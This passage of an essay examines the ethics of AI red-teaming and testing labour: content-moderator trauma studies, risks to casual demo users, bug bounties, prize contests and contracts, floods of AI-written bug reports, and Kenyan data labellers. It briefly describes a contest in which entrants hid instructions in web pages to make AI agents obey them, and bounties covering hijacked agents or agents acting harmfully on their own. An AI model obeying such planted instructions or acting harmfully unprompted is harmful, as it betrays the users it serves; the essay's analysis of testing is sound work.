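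Average scores for secondary trauma barely changed, from 21.1 in the first three months of employment to 21.2 after about a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and the satisfaction that moderators took in helping people fell slightly. The researchers take the steady trauma scores as a sign that the programme may protect people.

TaskUs ran the programme and employed both the moderators and the researchers, though the researchers did not deliver the sessions. The study had no control group, so nobody knows whether the scores would have stayed as steady without the programme. The researchers argue that withholding support from some moderators would have been unethical, but this assumes that the support works, which a trial would need to test. They could have compared two programmes instead, as they propose for future research.

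Only 131 of the 311 moderators had results for the last stage. The researchers could not tell whether the others had left the company, had joined too recently or had ignored the survey. If the most distressed people resigned, the average for those who remained could stay level even if the work made many people ill. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits before it hires them, so everyone in the programme had already passed one test of resilience.

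Average stress rose from 12.0 to 15.1 on a 40-point scale between the first stage and the last. But the researchers had added this measure late, and no moderator had a score at both stages. They found no significant rise over shorter periods. The study therefore does not show whether a year of this work made people more stressed.

The evidence for ordinary counselling is of the same kind. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but not significantly less distress. The services may have helped, or the people with the worst trauma may have stayed away. Most moderators said the services made them feel valued or heard, and 40 percent thought their mental health had improved.

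About three in ten moderators had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were considerably more distressed than the rest. Organisers who offer therapists at a public event should promise volunteers confidentiality.

Showing people less of the material is probably the most promising protection. Spence and DeMarco's figures support it, and Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure. Its effect is also uncertain, because no study discussed here randomly assigned people to different amounts of exposure over weeks or months. But it has an advantage over the techniques that use kittens or imaginary glass, because people can't have intrusive memories of pictures they never saw.

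### From the moderator to the casual user

The figures on moderators are a poor guide to what happens to someone who tries a text chatbot at home. The table lists the main differences between the two situations.

| | Employed moderator | Casual user of a text demo |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Often hours a day, for months or years | Usually a few bad messages, if any |
| Form | Pictures, video and text, often showing real victims | Text that the model composes |
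| Pace | Often a quota, with seconds for each decision | The user sets it |
| Selection | Some employers screen applicants | Anyone who meets the age limit |
| Stopping | May cost the moderator her job | Costs nothing |

BlenderBot 3's users saw far less harmful material than human content moderators do. The bot sent roughly nine messages in each conversation that users shared. If inappropriate messages occurred at the rate crowdworkers found and were evenly spread, about one conversation in ten would contain one. Lewitzka and colleagues report that human moderators assess roughly 700 to 2,000 of the more difficult violations a day.

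Also, much of what moderators see really happened, and part of their distress comes from watching another person suffer. A chatbot's invented account of torture has no victim. But the Korean participants saw only text, and it upset them because it was about them. A casual user who belongs to a group that a chatbot insults can have the same experience without having agreed to it. The comparison with moderators is closer when a demo produces pictures or video.

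Average results from screened adults may understate the danger to vulnerable members of the public. TaskUs screened its moderators and the Korean researchers screened their volunteers, but a public demo usually admits everyone who claims to be old enough. Its users will include people with PTSD, people who are depressed and people who have recently lost a child.

Being free to stop protects people, but they use that freedom less than one might expect. The Korean participants could leave at any time with full pay. Only one stopped early, by ten minutes, although five had reactions that worried the researchers. The participants may have felt an obligation to the researchers that a demo user would not feel. But curiosity and pride can also keep demo users going, especially when they have nearly got past a chatbot's defences.

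An enthusiast who spends every evening trying to get an AI system to produce cruel content loses most of the advantages in the right-hand column. She may also find it harder to get a diagnosis of PTSD, even if she has every symptom, because the psychiatric manual DSM-5 counts exposure through a screen as a possible cause only if it is related to work. It is unclear whether unpaid testing would qualify.

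### Small risks and large crowds

A casual user's risk is probably tiny, but a popular demo can have many casual users. In an invented example, a developer can test a model with 20 hired red-teamers or open it to a million people. If one in 20 red-teamers and one in 10,000 members of the public would suffer a month of bad sleep and intrusive thoughts, hiring red-teamers would harm one person and opening the model to the public would harm 100.

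Each red-teamer then runs 500 times the risk of a member of the public. But the developer should expect the demo to do more harm overall, with 100 members of the public harmed compared with one red-teamer.

An average risk can also hide large differences between users. Suppose that 20,000 of the million users are especially vulnerable because of something in their past, and that the demo harms one in 250 of them, or 80 people. If it also harms one in 49,000 of the remaining 980,000, or 20 people, the total is still 100, but four-fifths of the harm falls on 2 percent of the users.

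In this example, a warning that kept half of the vulnerable people away would prevent 40 of the 100 cases and cost the developer almost nothing. The warning would have to describe plainly what the model might produce, so that people could recognise what they needed to avoid. It is uncertain whether such warnings keep vulnerable people away. McDonough and colleagues cite research in which people who expected a warning to soften their reaction ended up feeling worse, so a developer should test whether its warning works.

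The developer would struggle to notice any of this harm. If 5 percent of adults have a month of bad sleep anyway, 50,000 of the million users would have one without the demo, and the demo would add only 100 more. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 90 percent chance of missing all 100.

Small events can't settle the matter either. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if nobody in a group comes to harm, the true risk could still be as high as about three divided by the size of the group. If the organisers of DEF CON's 2023 event had followed up all 2,244 testers and found every one of them well, the risk could still have been as high as about one in 750. Among a million people, that would mean more than 1,300 cases.

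Releasing the model may still be justified despite these numbers. If the demo's users find a fault that would have hurt thousands of later customers, the release may prevent more harm than it causes. Many people would also accept a risk of one in 10,000 for an evening's entertainment if somebody told them about it. But a tiny risk to each user doesn't mean that nobody will be harmed, because the developer is taking that risk a million times.

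## Do bounties, prizes and contracts pay testers fairly?

Computer security researchers argued about unpaid testing long before chatbots. In March 2009, at the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, Charlie Miller broke into an Apple laptop through a flaw in its Safari browser. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* records that when an interviewer asked whether he had considered reporting the flaw to Apple, he replied, "I never give up free bugs." He said the work clearly had value because Apple paid its own staff to do it. Miller and fellow researchers Alex Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi called their campaign No More Free Bugs. In a message that Tinnes (2009) quoted, Miller asked colleagues to put the campaign's logo on their conference slides and stop giving away their work.

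At the time, most software companies offered outsiders little more than a mention in a published notice. A researcher at the security firm Sophos accused Miller of being cavalier about the safety of other people's data. Miller (2009) argued on a mailing list for security researchers that paying for flaws would make the public safer, because more people would look for them and report them. In another message, Miller (2009) suggested that the big software companies should finance a common fund to pay independent researchers, much like the tax that Bartolo and colleagues later proposed for AI. Rutkowska (2009), in *Re: No more free bugs*, doubted that the companies would care if researchers stopped reporting, though she thought some might pay if half of those researchers turned to crime.

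Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began offering $500 for serious security flaws in 2004. Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, followed by Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013, though Apple did not open its bounty to everyone until 2019. Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies says paying hackers for bugs was once a radical idea but has become common, and that buyers include Starbucks and the US Department of Defense.

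The protest probably deserves only part of the credit, because governments and brokers were also buying security flaws, and a researcher whom Apple ignored could sell to them. There is no such black market for examples of offensive or biased chatbot behaviour, so Rutkowska's doubt is more convincing there than it was for browsers.

### Paying for results

A bug bounty pays for a result, a prize contest pays for a rank, and a paid contract pays for time. The invented developer's demo attracted 5,000 people for half an hour each, and 50 of them found a new fault. A bounty of $1,000 for each finder would have cost the developer $50,000, an average of $10 per tester. A contract at $25 an hour would have paid each tester slightly more, $12.50. But under the bounty, 50 people would have received $1,000 each and the other 99 percent would have received nothing.

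| How the developer pays | Total cost | A tester who finds nothing gets | A tester who finds a fault gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for each finder | $50,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Ten prizes of $5,000 for the best reports | $50,000 | $0 | $5,000 for ten finders, $0 for forty |
| $25 an hour | $62,500 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| $15 an hour and $500 for each finder | $62,500 | $7.50 | $507.50 |

If a bounty hunter has a 1 percent chance of finding something in each half-hour, she still has a two-thirds chance of having earned nothing even after 20 hours. On average she would make $400 for those hours, while the hourly contract would guarantee her $500. The odds are better for skilled testers and worse for beginners.

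The bounty isn't always cheap for the developer either. It costs $1,000 per fault, which is less than the $1,250 the developer would spend on hired testers who worked at the public's pace, but more than the $625 it would spend on testers who worked twice as fast. Its main attraction is that the developer pays nothing if nobody finds a fault. The testers carry that risk instead, and they are less able to bear it, because a company can spread the cost of fruitless hours over thousands of people and a single tester with rent to pay can't.

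Developers usually pay only for the first report of a fault, which adds to the risk. If the 50 finders had discovered only 30 different faults between them, the developer would have saved $20,000, and 20 people would have earned nothing for finding a real fault. Their reports would still have been useful, since a fault that several people run into is probably common.

*Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022) describes how this feels to people who do it regularly, based on interviews with more than 40 people about bounties in computer security. It compares bounty hunting to gig work because hackers do piecework, and companies welcome people of many backgrounds but deny them the job security and access that their own security staff have. A passage quoted in *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (2022) describes this gap as much wider than the one between temporary and permanent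 employees at Google or Apple.

This is a serious criticism of bounties as a livelihood, but a weaker one of bounties as a hobby. A salaried engineer who hunts bugs on Sundays can treat a month without a reward as bad luck, and may prefer one chance of $1,000 to a hundred payments of $10. The same terms are much harsher for someone who depends on the income, and a developer doesn't usually know which kind of tester it is dealing with.

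Hunters have complaints besides the odds. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) studied hunters' own views because earlier research had relied mostly on data from the programmes. It found that hunters valued money and the chance to learn above other benefits, and that their worst problems were with communication, including slow replies and disputes. Disputes are hard to avoid when the company that pays for a report also decides whether it counts and how serious it is.

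Uzonyi (2026), an independent researcher, reported that ChatGPT had exposed private information, including health information, across users' accounts. He filed the report through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for clients. By his account, reviewers mishandled the report, then reopened it, accepted it and gave it the highest priority rating. OpenAI paid him $2,000. He also describes a difficulty peculiar to AI: a reviewer who sees a stranger's medical details in a chatbot's answer may not know whether the system leaked them or made them up. This is only the finder's side, but a reviewer's wrong guess can lose the finder the whole fee at no personal loss to the reviewer.

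### Which harms earn money

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, it offered rewards of up to $20,000 but asked people to report harmful model behaviour on a separate form, without pay. The company explained that such problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed," according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

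This argument has some merit. An engineer can fix a security flaw in a login page and check that it stays fixed, but a tendency to flatter people runs through the whole model, and the developer learns very little from the hundredth example of it. That is a reason to pay for evidence of a general pattern, as Cattell's group did at DEF CON in 2024, rather than to pay nothing.

OpenAI's first bounty was a small source of income for outsiders. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that the company had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, about two a week, when 400 million people used its products weekly. That month, OpenAI announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that it was raising the top reward to $100,000.

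The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 partly reversed the exclusion. It pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that testers can reproduce consistently, SecurityWeek reports. Besides hijacked agents, it covers agents that take harmful actions on their own, provided the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the report points to a discrete remedy. That last condition retains the reasoning of 2023. Someone who shows that a chatbot's answers are subtly contemptuous of old people may have found a real harm, but she can't point to a discrete remedy for it.

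In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards again, this time for security flaws. Pogorelec reports that the middle of the range for a medium, high or critical flaw is now, on average, over four times what it was. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for a well-documented report and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000, about 23 times the top safety reward. OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days.

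The five loyalty tiers pay larger bonuses to people who have already succeeded. This may keep good hunters from leaving, but it also widens the income gap between regulars and newcomers.

Wertheimer's test of a fair price would justify some, but not all, of the gap between security and safety rewards. Finding a critical security flaw takes rare skill, and other buyers would pay well for it. But a chatbot that reliably tells frightened patients to stop taking their tablets could hurt more people than a leak of company secrets. On Wertheimer's test, the lack of another buyer for that discovery shouldn't lower its price.

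### Paying for rank

Twitter showed in 2021 that a company could pay outsiders to find bias in its software. It published the program that decided how to crop pictures in people's feeds, and invited people at DEF CON to show whom it might harm. Entrants had to argue how serious the harm was and how many people it would affect. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He gradually altered computer-generated faces and found that the program favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another winning entry showed that it favoured English text over Arabic.

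Twitter called this a bounty, but it was a prize contest, because only the best entries won money. The company already knew that the program was biased and had begun to use it less. Even so, the contest weakens the claim that harmful behaviour is too vague to reward, because the judges compared quite different harms on one scale. It was also cheap for Twitter, which paid about $7,000 in prizes for work that would have kept a research assistant busy for some time.

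The contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026 offered far more prize money, with $300,000 sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The organisers released new tasks each week until November 2. Entrants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task, such as a web page, and tried to make the agent obey them. Kahn reports that a person had to direct any AI agent that an entrant used, and that the organisers would bar anyone who let one run unsupervised.

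About 15,000 people belong to Gray Swan's online community. If all of them had entered, the prize money would have averaged $20 per person. Far fewer probably competed seriously, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to do it, and that the community would shrink too if his company didn't work to keep its members interested. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer.

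Gray Swan also offers beginner exercises, training certificates and, for top performers, invitations to join paid work. These have some value, particularly for someone without a technical degree. But the *Huffington Post*'s bloggers also received exposure and promotion, and a certificate is useful only if the next employer respects it.

The sponsors of an AI contest pay only the winners but learn from everyone, because even a failed attack shows that the developer's defences held. Defenders of contests can say that the losers knew the rules, as the losers of a chess tournament do. The comparison is fair as far as consent goes, but a chess player's defeat is of no use to the tournament's sponsors.

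Luck also affects who wins. At the 2009 contest where Miller broke into the laptop, another contestant had a way into Safari too. Miller explained on the mailing list that he beat this rival because the organisers drew Miller's name first.

### Paying for time

Paid contracts remove most of this luck. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI starts with the risks that seem most important for a particular model, then looks for outside experts whose profession, language or background suits those risks. It gives them instructions, access to the model and a format for recording what they find. OpenAI warned members of its Red Teaming Network that projects were often confidential, sometimes indefinitely. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair compensation but don't say what rate would be fair.

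An hourly contract suits work in which the developer chooses the task. A chemist who checks a model's answers about solvents and finds them all harmless has done what the developer asked, but a bounty would pay her nothing. Contracts also make it easier to pay testers for a briefing beforehand, breaks and a conversation afterwards.

Contracts have drawbacks for testers too. A member of OpenAI's network may get only five hours of work a year. That would bring in $125 at the invented example's rate of $25 an hour, though chemistry experts presumably charge more. A flat rate also pays nothing extra for an important discovery. The finder in the example gets $12.50 for a report that might be worth several hundred dollars to the developer. The combination in the last row of the table looks fairer than either pure scheme, because it pays everybody something for their time and adds a reward for those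 who find something.

Companies also buy testing from other companies. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using its models to look for weaknesses. Employees of such a firm earn a salary whether or not they find anything. But a generous fee to the firm doesn't guarantee its testers a decent wage. Content moderators employed through contractors have complained about this for years.

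### Machine-written reports

Bounties rest on the assumption that writing a plausible report takes effort, and the growth of AI tools has undermined it. The first well-known example was curl, a free program for transferring data that a small team maintains. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty at the start of February 2026 to remove the incentive to send in rubbish. The team had received seven reports in 16 hours and 20 since New Year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026). The reports took a long time to sort out, and although some described genuine bugs, none identified a security vulnerability.

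That April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the rubbish reports had stopped. According to daily.dev's summary of the post (2026), the number of reports had still doubled again, nearly all showed signs of AI assistance, and the team confirmed 15 or 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but the AI tools also improved during those months, so it is hard to say how much removing the money helped to stop the rubbish.

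Better reports still take time to check. If the developer in the example needs 50 valid reports and confirms 15.5 percent of those it receives, it would have to check about 320. *AI bug bounty in 2026* (2026) quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who says maintainers may lose two to eight unbudgeted hours to a report. At that rate, checking 320 reports would take 640 to 2,560 hours. The higher figure exceeds the 2,500 hours that the public spent on testing. Checking a chatbot's answer is often quicker than checking a software flaw, but showing that the answer is part of a pattern may not be.

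In March 2026, Google began to require stronger proof from people reporting flaws in its open-source software, because some AI-generated reports described attacks that could not work (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). It still could not keep up, and on October 1 it suspended most of its bounty programme for this software, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google explained that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). It said it would still deal with reports it had already received and would give news of a new format in early 2027. Google had spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting easier (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026).

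A machine-written report takes its sender a few minutes and perhaps a few dollars, but someone else may spend hours handling it. At Google that person is a paid employee, but much open-source software depends on volunteers, so a scheme meant to end unpaid work for finders can create it for maintainers. *AI bug bounty in 2026* lists several projects that gave up or changed their schemes. Node.js paused its bounty in April after losing outside funding, and Nextcloud closed its own because the workload was unsustainable. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (2025) studies the hidden coordination that other people must do before a hacker's report is useful, which it calls articulation work. Bounty platforms earn money by connecting hackers with clients, but they leave much of this coordination to others.

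Honest testers lose out as well. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after such a flood. Private schemes make reports easier to sort because the company knows whom it has invited, but they also make it harder for an unknown person with one good report to get a hearing.

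Prices are changing too. Google has cut its rewards for flaws in Chrome and raised some of those for Android, where the maximum is now $1.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. For Android, it gives priority to the kinds of flaw that AI tools have difficulty finding. This is a sensible way for Google to spend its money, but a hunter who spent years learning to find one kind of flaw can lose her income once AI tools can find it.

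Sorting submissions can also expose people to offensive content. If a developer paid for every new way of getting a model to produce racist abuse, people would use machines to generate thousands of such conversations. Somebody would then have to read them, just as crowdworkers had to read what BlenderBot's users typed. Another model could discard the duplicates and obvious failures, but a person would probably still judge the doubtful ones. A badly designed bounty could therefore expose more people to abuse than it spared. I think this is a better reason for excluding offensive text than the one OpenAI gave in 2023.

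### Can money tempt people into harm?

Another objection is that payment might persuade people to look at things they would otherwise refuse to see. Research ethicists call this undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it leads someone to take a risk against her better judgement. Ethics committees often share the Belmont commission's worry about large rewards.

A payment can change someone's mind without being an undue inducement. Most people would not go to work without pay, but we don't usually think that wages corrupt their judgement. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has argued that undue inducement requires a risk of serious harm that a reasonable person would not accept. On his view, an ethics committee should reject a study that carries such a risk, whatever it pays, and a large payment does no wrong if the study doesn't carry one. By the same argument, if material is too dangerous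 to show a tester for $500, it is also too dangerous to show her without pay.

The evidence from medicine is fairly reassuring. Halpern and colleagues reported in 2021 on two real clinical trials whose organisers randomly offered patients different sums for enrolling, up to $500 in one trial and $300 in the other. Offering more money raised enrolment in the first trial but not in the second. The researchers did not find that it made people less sensitive to risk in either trial.

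Emanuel's reply works less well when the risk varies widely between people. An hour of exposure to simulated child abuse might be tolerable for most adults and terrible for someone who was abused as a child. A committee can approve the task only if such people stay out, and payment gives them a reason to hide their history. In a survey of pharmacy students published in 2004, Bentley and Thacker found that higher payments did not stop people from seeing the risks of a hypothetical study, but did make them somewhat more willing to conceal things from the researchers. The Korean study of stereotypes screened out seven applicants for a session that paid $38. Some of them might have answered the questionnaire differently if the session had paid $1,000.

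The form of payment probably matters more than the amount. A tester who keeps a fixed session fee even if she leaves early loses no money by stopping, while one who gets $1,000 for the first success has a strong reason to continue when she wants to stop. Undue inducement is therefore a greater worry for bounties and prizes than for contracts. A developer that wants people to make a system produce disturbing content should pay for their time, limit their hours, and avoid paying more for more disturbing material.

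### Can money drive out goodwill?

Payment may also weaken the motives that bring volunteers to testing. Someone who tests AI to make it safer for her neighbours may enjoy the work less, or do it less well, once it becomes a badly paid job.

Economists have found this effect in some settings. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which Israeli school pupils collected for charity door to door. Pupils who were promised 1 percent of what they raised, from the researchers' own money, collected about a third less than pupils who were promised nothing. Those promised 10 percent collected more than those promised 1 percent, but slightly less than the unpaid pupils.

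Their title is decent advice for developers. A $10 voucher for half an hour with a chatbot could make a civic-minded visitor feel that her help was worth little. A $1,000 reward for a serious discovery is unlikely to have the same effect, and bug hunters rank money among their main reasons for taking part. Anyone who finds payment distasteful can also turn it down or give it away, although refusing money is not quite the same as never having been offered any.

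People sent curl more reports after its bounty ended, which suggests that people will still report without payment. But AI had made reports much easier to produce, so the increase is little evidence of goodwill.

It may not always be bad to lose a civic motive, either. If an offer of payment makes a tester see her forty hours of careful reports as work, much as AOL's volunteers came to see their own volunteering, she may have come to understand her situation better.

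### Paying for silence

Developers often pay for testers' secrecy as well as their work. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without their safeguards, and admits only vetted people who sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's private bounty on biological risks also requires a nondisclosure agreement, which is understandable given the subject.

The terms are hardest on people who don't win. In a private bounty, testers who find nothing, or who report a flaw after someone else has, get no money for their time but have still promised to keep quiet. A developer that needs everyone's secrecy could pay a modest fee to everyone who signs the confidentiality agreement, in addition to any bounty.

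Secrecy can also keep pay low. A developer knows what it has paid for every earlier report, but testers who aren't allowed to discuss their fees can't find out what their own reports are worth. A confidentiality agreement could keep a dangerous method secret and still let testers talk about pay, working conditions and how the company treated them.

Accepting payment doesn't always stop a tester from criticizing the company publicly. Uzonyi took $2,000 from OpenAI and still published a complaint about how it handled his report, on the website of the platform that ran the bounty.

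## Who ends up doing the testing?

A developer who pays every tester fairly can still leave the worst work to the people least able to refuse it. Research ethics offers two standards for judging how organisers divide such work: burdens should not fall on people who are already worse off, and people who carry the burdens should share in the benefits.

In *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, MacKay and Saylor treat medical research as a joint project in which the people involved should divide the work and the gains fairly. They quote the Belmont Report's warning against "placing further burdens on already burdened persons". People who are neither poor nor ill and who run the least risk are therefore best placed to take on a burdensome study. The main gain from research is knowledge, and they argue that studies must include enough kinds of people for that knowledge to benefit everyone fairly.

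In AI testing, the equivalent gain is a safer system. A woman who spends an evening getting a chatbot to insult her religion shares in that gain if the developer fixes the fault and people of her religion then encounter fewer insults. If the developer does nothing with her report, she has borne the burden without sharing in that gain, even if she was paid.

Unpaid testing may do better on the first standard than paid testing, because people who volunteer a weekend can usually afford to, while paid piecework attracts people who need the money. But volunteers with time to spare are unlikely to represent everyone a system can hurt. Someone with two jobs and a prepaid phone may run into failures that these volunteers would never think of.

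### Interns, recent graduates and women

*Organization Matters* gives some idea of who does the work inside organisations. For this 2025 study, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, in universities and on government projects. They were in their mid-twenties on average, and more than half had less than a year of experience. On one government project, six junior red-teamers tested a system that 17 senior engineers defended. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns.

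Ren and colleagues conclude that the work often falls to students, recent graduates and women. The interviews support the point about junior staff better than the one about women, since 15 of the 17 interviewees were men. The researchers also recruited interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, so the sample can't show how common any arrangement is.

The account of how women took over testing AI pornography comes mainly from one interviewee, who worked for an e-commerce company. She said most of her team were men when she joined. A male colleague who had already resigned told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life, and her manager thought it could damage men's health. Men who disliked the task moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, so they gradually gave them the task.

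Testing work can end up unfairly divided without anyone planning it. If a manager moves everyone who complains to other work, the people who remain will be those who don't complain, whether or not the pictures bother them. Guides to red-teaming often recommend letting testers opt out, but that protects only people who feel safe doing so, and an intern hoping for a permanent job may not.

The junior testers also had little influence over what happened next. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the engineers defending the system win, to avoid trouble later. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Another interviewee said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". The testers' treatment fell short of both standards, because they had little power to refuse the work and little assurance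 that it would make anything safer.

### Asking people to explain their own mistreatment

Organisers who want to find insults and stereotypes have good reason to ask the people whom the insults target. In the study by Weidinger and colleagues, members of a targeted group were more sensitive to harm than outsiders. But the experience that makes someone a good tester can also make the testing painful. The Korean students became distressed while testing a chatbot for stereotypes about themselves.

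*Epistemic Exploitation*, by the philosopher Berenstain (2016), describes a related problem in ordinary life. She uses the term for when privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression those people face. The work is tiring and unpaid, and hardly anyone recognises it as work.

In Berenstain's example, a white stranger touches the hair of a Black woman, Amina, who tells her to stop. Amina's white companion, Ben, then asks why she was so rude. If Amina explains, she has to do a job she is too tired for. If she refuses, Ben may decide that she is angry and unreasonable. Berenstain calls this a double bind. Ben can also doubt Amina's explanation, and then she will have to defend it. Even if he accepts it, she has educated him with time and energy she could have used for something else.

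Most volunteers at a testing event are not in Amina's position. Berenstain's description excludes people who freely choose to teach others about their oppression, and someone who answers an open call could have ignored it without penalty. The description fits an employee better. Suppose a manager asks the only Black engineer on a team to check whether a chatbot's jokes are racist. If she declines, she may seem unhelpful, and if she agrees, her colleagues may question her verdict on each joke. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies rely unfairly on their minority employees in this way.

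Paying the engineer extra would recognise that she is doing work, but she would still be under pressure to do it and have to argue about the jokes. The organiser of a public event can create similar pressure by approaching a small community group that relies on the company for donations.

Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, agrees that people should avoid the habits Berenstain criticises, but objects that her account ends up creating more barriers. This might happen in AI testing if a developer, afraid of exploiting people, took the convenient option of never asking them anything.

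### Who gains from being included?

In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) ask what marginalised people get in return for helping to improve an AI system. They imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who wants to preserve her country's culture. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese objects so that its image generator will depict them properly, but gives her no share in the data or the model.

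The company may then charge for the improved generator, so Thuy's community has to pay for something its own knowledge made possible. Some people in the community may lack reliable internet or be unable to use the interface. Even if advertisers everywhere use accurate pictures of Vietnamese life, better media representation doesn't by itself make anyone less poor. Thuy's work could also hurt her community. A textbook publisher that once paid Vietnamese advisers might use the generator instead, and other people could use it to make convincing fakes.

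Thuy is hypothetical, and some of these complaints are weaker than others. Many people, including car factory workers, help make things they later have to buy. The textbook publisher example is more troubling, because Thuy sold her expertise for a single fee and may have reduced what anyone will pay for it in future.

Testing for abuse offers a more direct benefit than Thuy's labelling. If a developer stops a popular chatbot from repeating a slur, the people the slur targets benefit even if they never use the chatbot. But they benefit only if the developer acts, and Dalal and colleagues point out that researchers don't always know whether community feedback will improve a model. They want organisers to tell participants what the promised benefits depend on.

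### The cost of leaving people out

Dalal and colleagues still think that marginalised groups should take part. If they don't, other people decide what counts as harm to them. Gillespie and colleagues report that when social media companies began by using their own staff to judge content, they often underestimated the harms faced by women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities.

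Medicine has a more serious example of what can happen when a group is left out of testing. Researchers kept pregnant women out of many clinical trials because they considered the women vulnerable or the risks too high. As a result, doctors lack evidence about whether many treatments are safe and effective in pregnancy.

An interviewee in *Organization Matters* was on a team building a therapy chatbot. Psychologists suggested standard questionnaires, but many users were confused or dissatisfied by them, and the length made some resistant or anxious. The team shortened the questionnaires. Troubled users had shown the team something the experts had missed, and the team felt it owed them something in return. If a user showed signs of distress, the team offered to talk in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. "We see this as our duty because users are helping us test the system,"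 he said.

MacKay, in *Fair Subject Selection in Clinical and Social Scientific Research*, explains how he and Saylor would settle such conflicts. They would usually include the people whom researchers need to learn about, even if others could bear the burden more easily. But they would exclude anyone for whom the risk is unacceptably high. They allow some unfairness in choosing participants if it meets three conditions:

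1. It significantly advances one of the researchers' purposes.
2. The researchers have no less unfair way to achieve this that would not put an undue burden on them.
3. The purpose is valuable enough to outweigh both the wrong and whatever other purposes it frustrates.

The second condition rules out a lot in AI testing. A developer can read what people have already written about the insults they face before asking anyone to go through them again, and it doesn't need two hundred volunteers to provoke the same slur. MacKay and Saylor also suggest that a sponsor may be able to include everyone fairly across its studies as a whole, so a developer need not recruit from every group for every test.

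Their procedure covers clinical research with competent adults, and MacKay warns against applying it directly elsewhere. A medical trial may lead to a treatment, which can justify a heavier burden on participants than a small improvement in a chatbot's politeness can. He is also concerned about people outside the study, since findings about a minority can lead to discrimination against members who never took part. An organiser could cause similar harm by publishing the prompts that produced the most effective abuse of a group.

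### Reading abuse in Nairobi

Some of the people who see the worst material are paid data labellers rather than volunteers or red-teamers. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for Time, Perrigo (2023) described how OpenAI built a filter to keep abuse out of ChatGPT. The filter was an AI model trained on examples that people had labelled. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, the outsourcing firm that also employed Facebook's moderators in Nairobi. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail.

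About three dozen workers read and labelled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of them and saw payslips and internal documents. The companies disputed parts of the account.

| Subject | Workers' accounts and documents | The companies' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
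| OpenAI's hourly payment to Sama | $12.50 | Sama: this covered all its costs, including salaries, benefits and infrastructure |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Sama: licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups |
| Responsibility | All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally | OpenAI: it set no productivity targets, and Sama managed pay and mental health care |

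According to the workers' figures, the most junior of them earned 5 to 8 cents per passage, and some passages had more than 1,000 words. Sama's lower workload figure and its lowest wage would put the rate at about 19 cents per passage. At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

One man had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. The accounts of the four people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't show how the other thirty or so fared. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. If the workers' accounts are right, they mostly didn't receive these protections.

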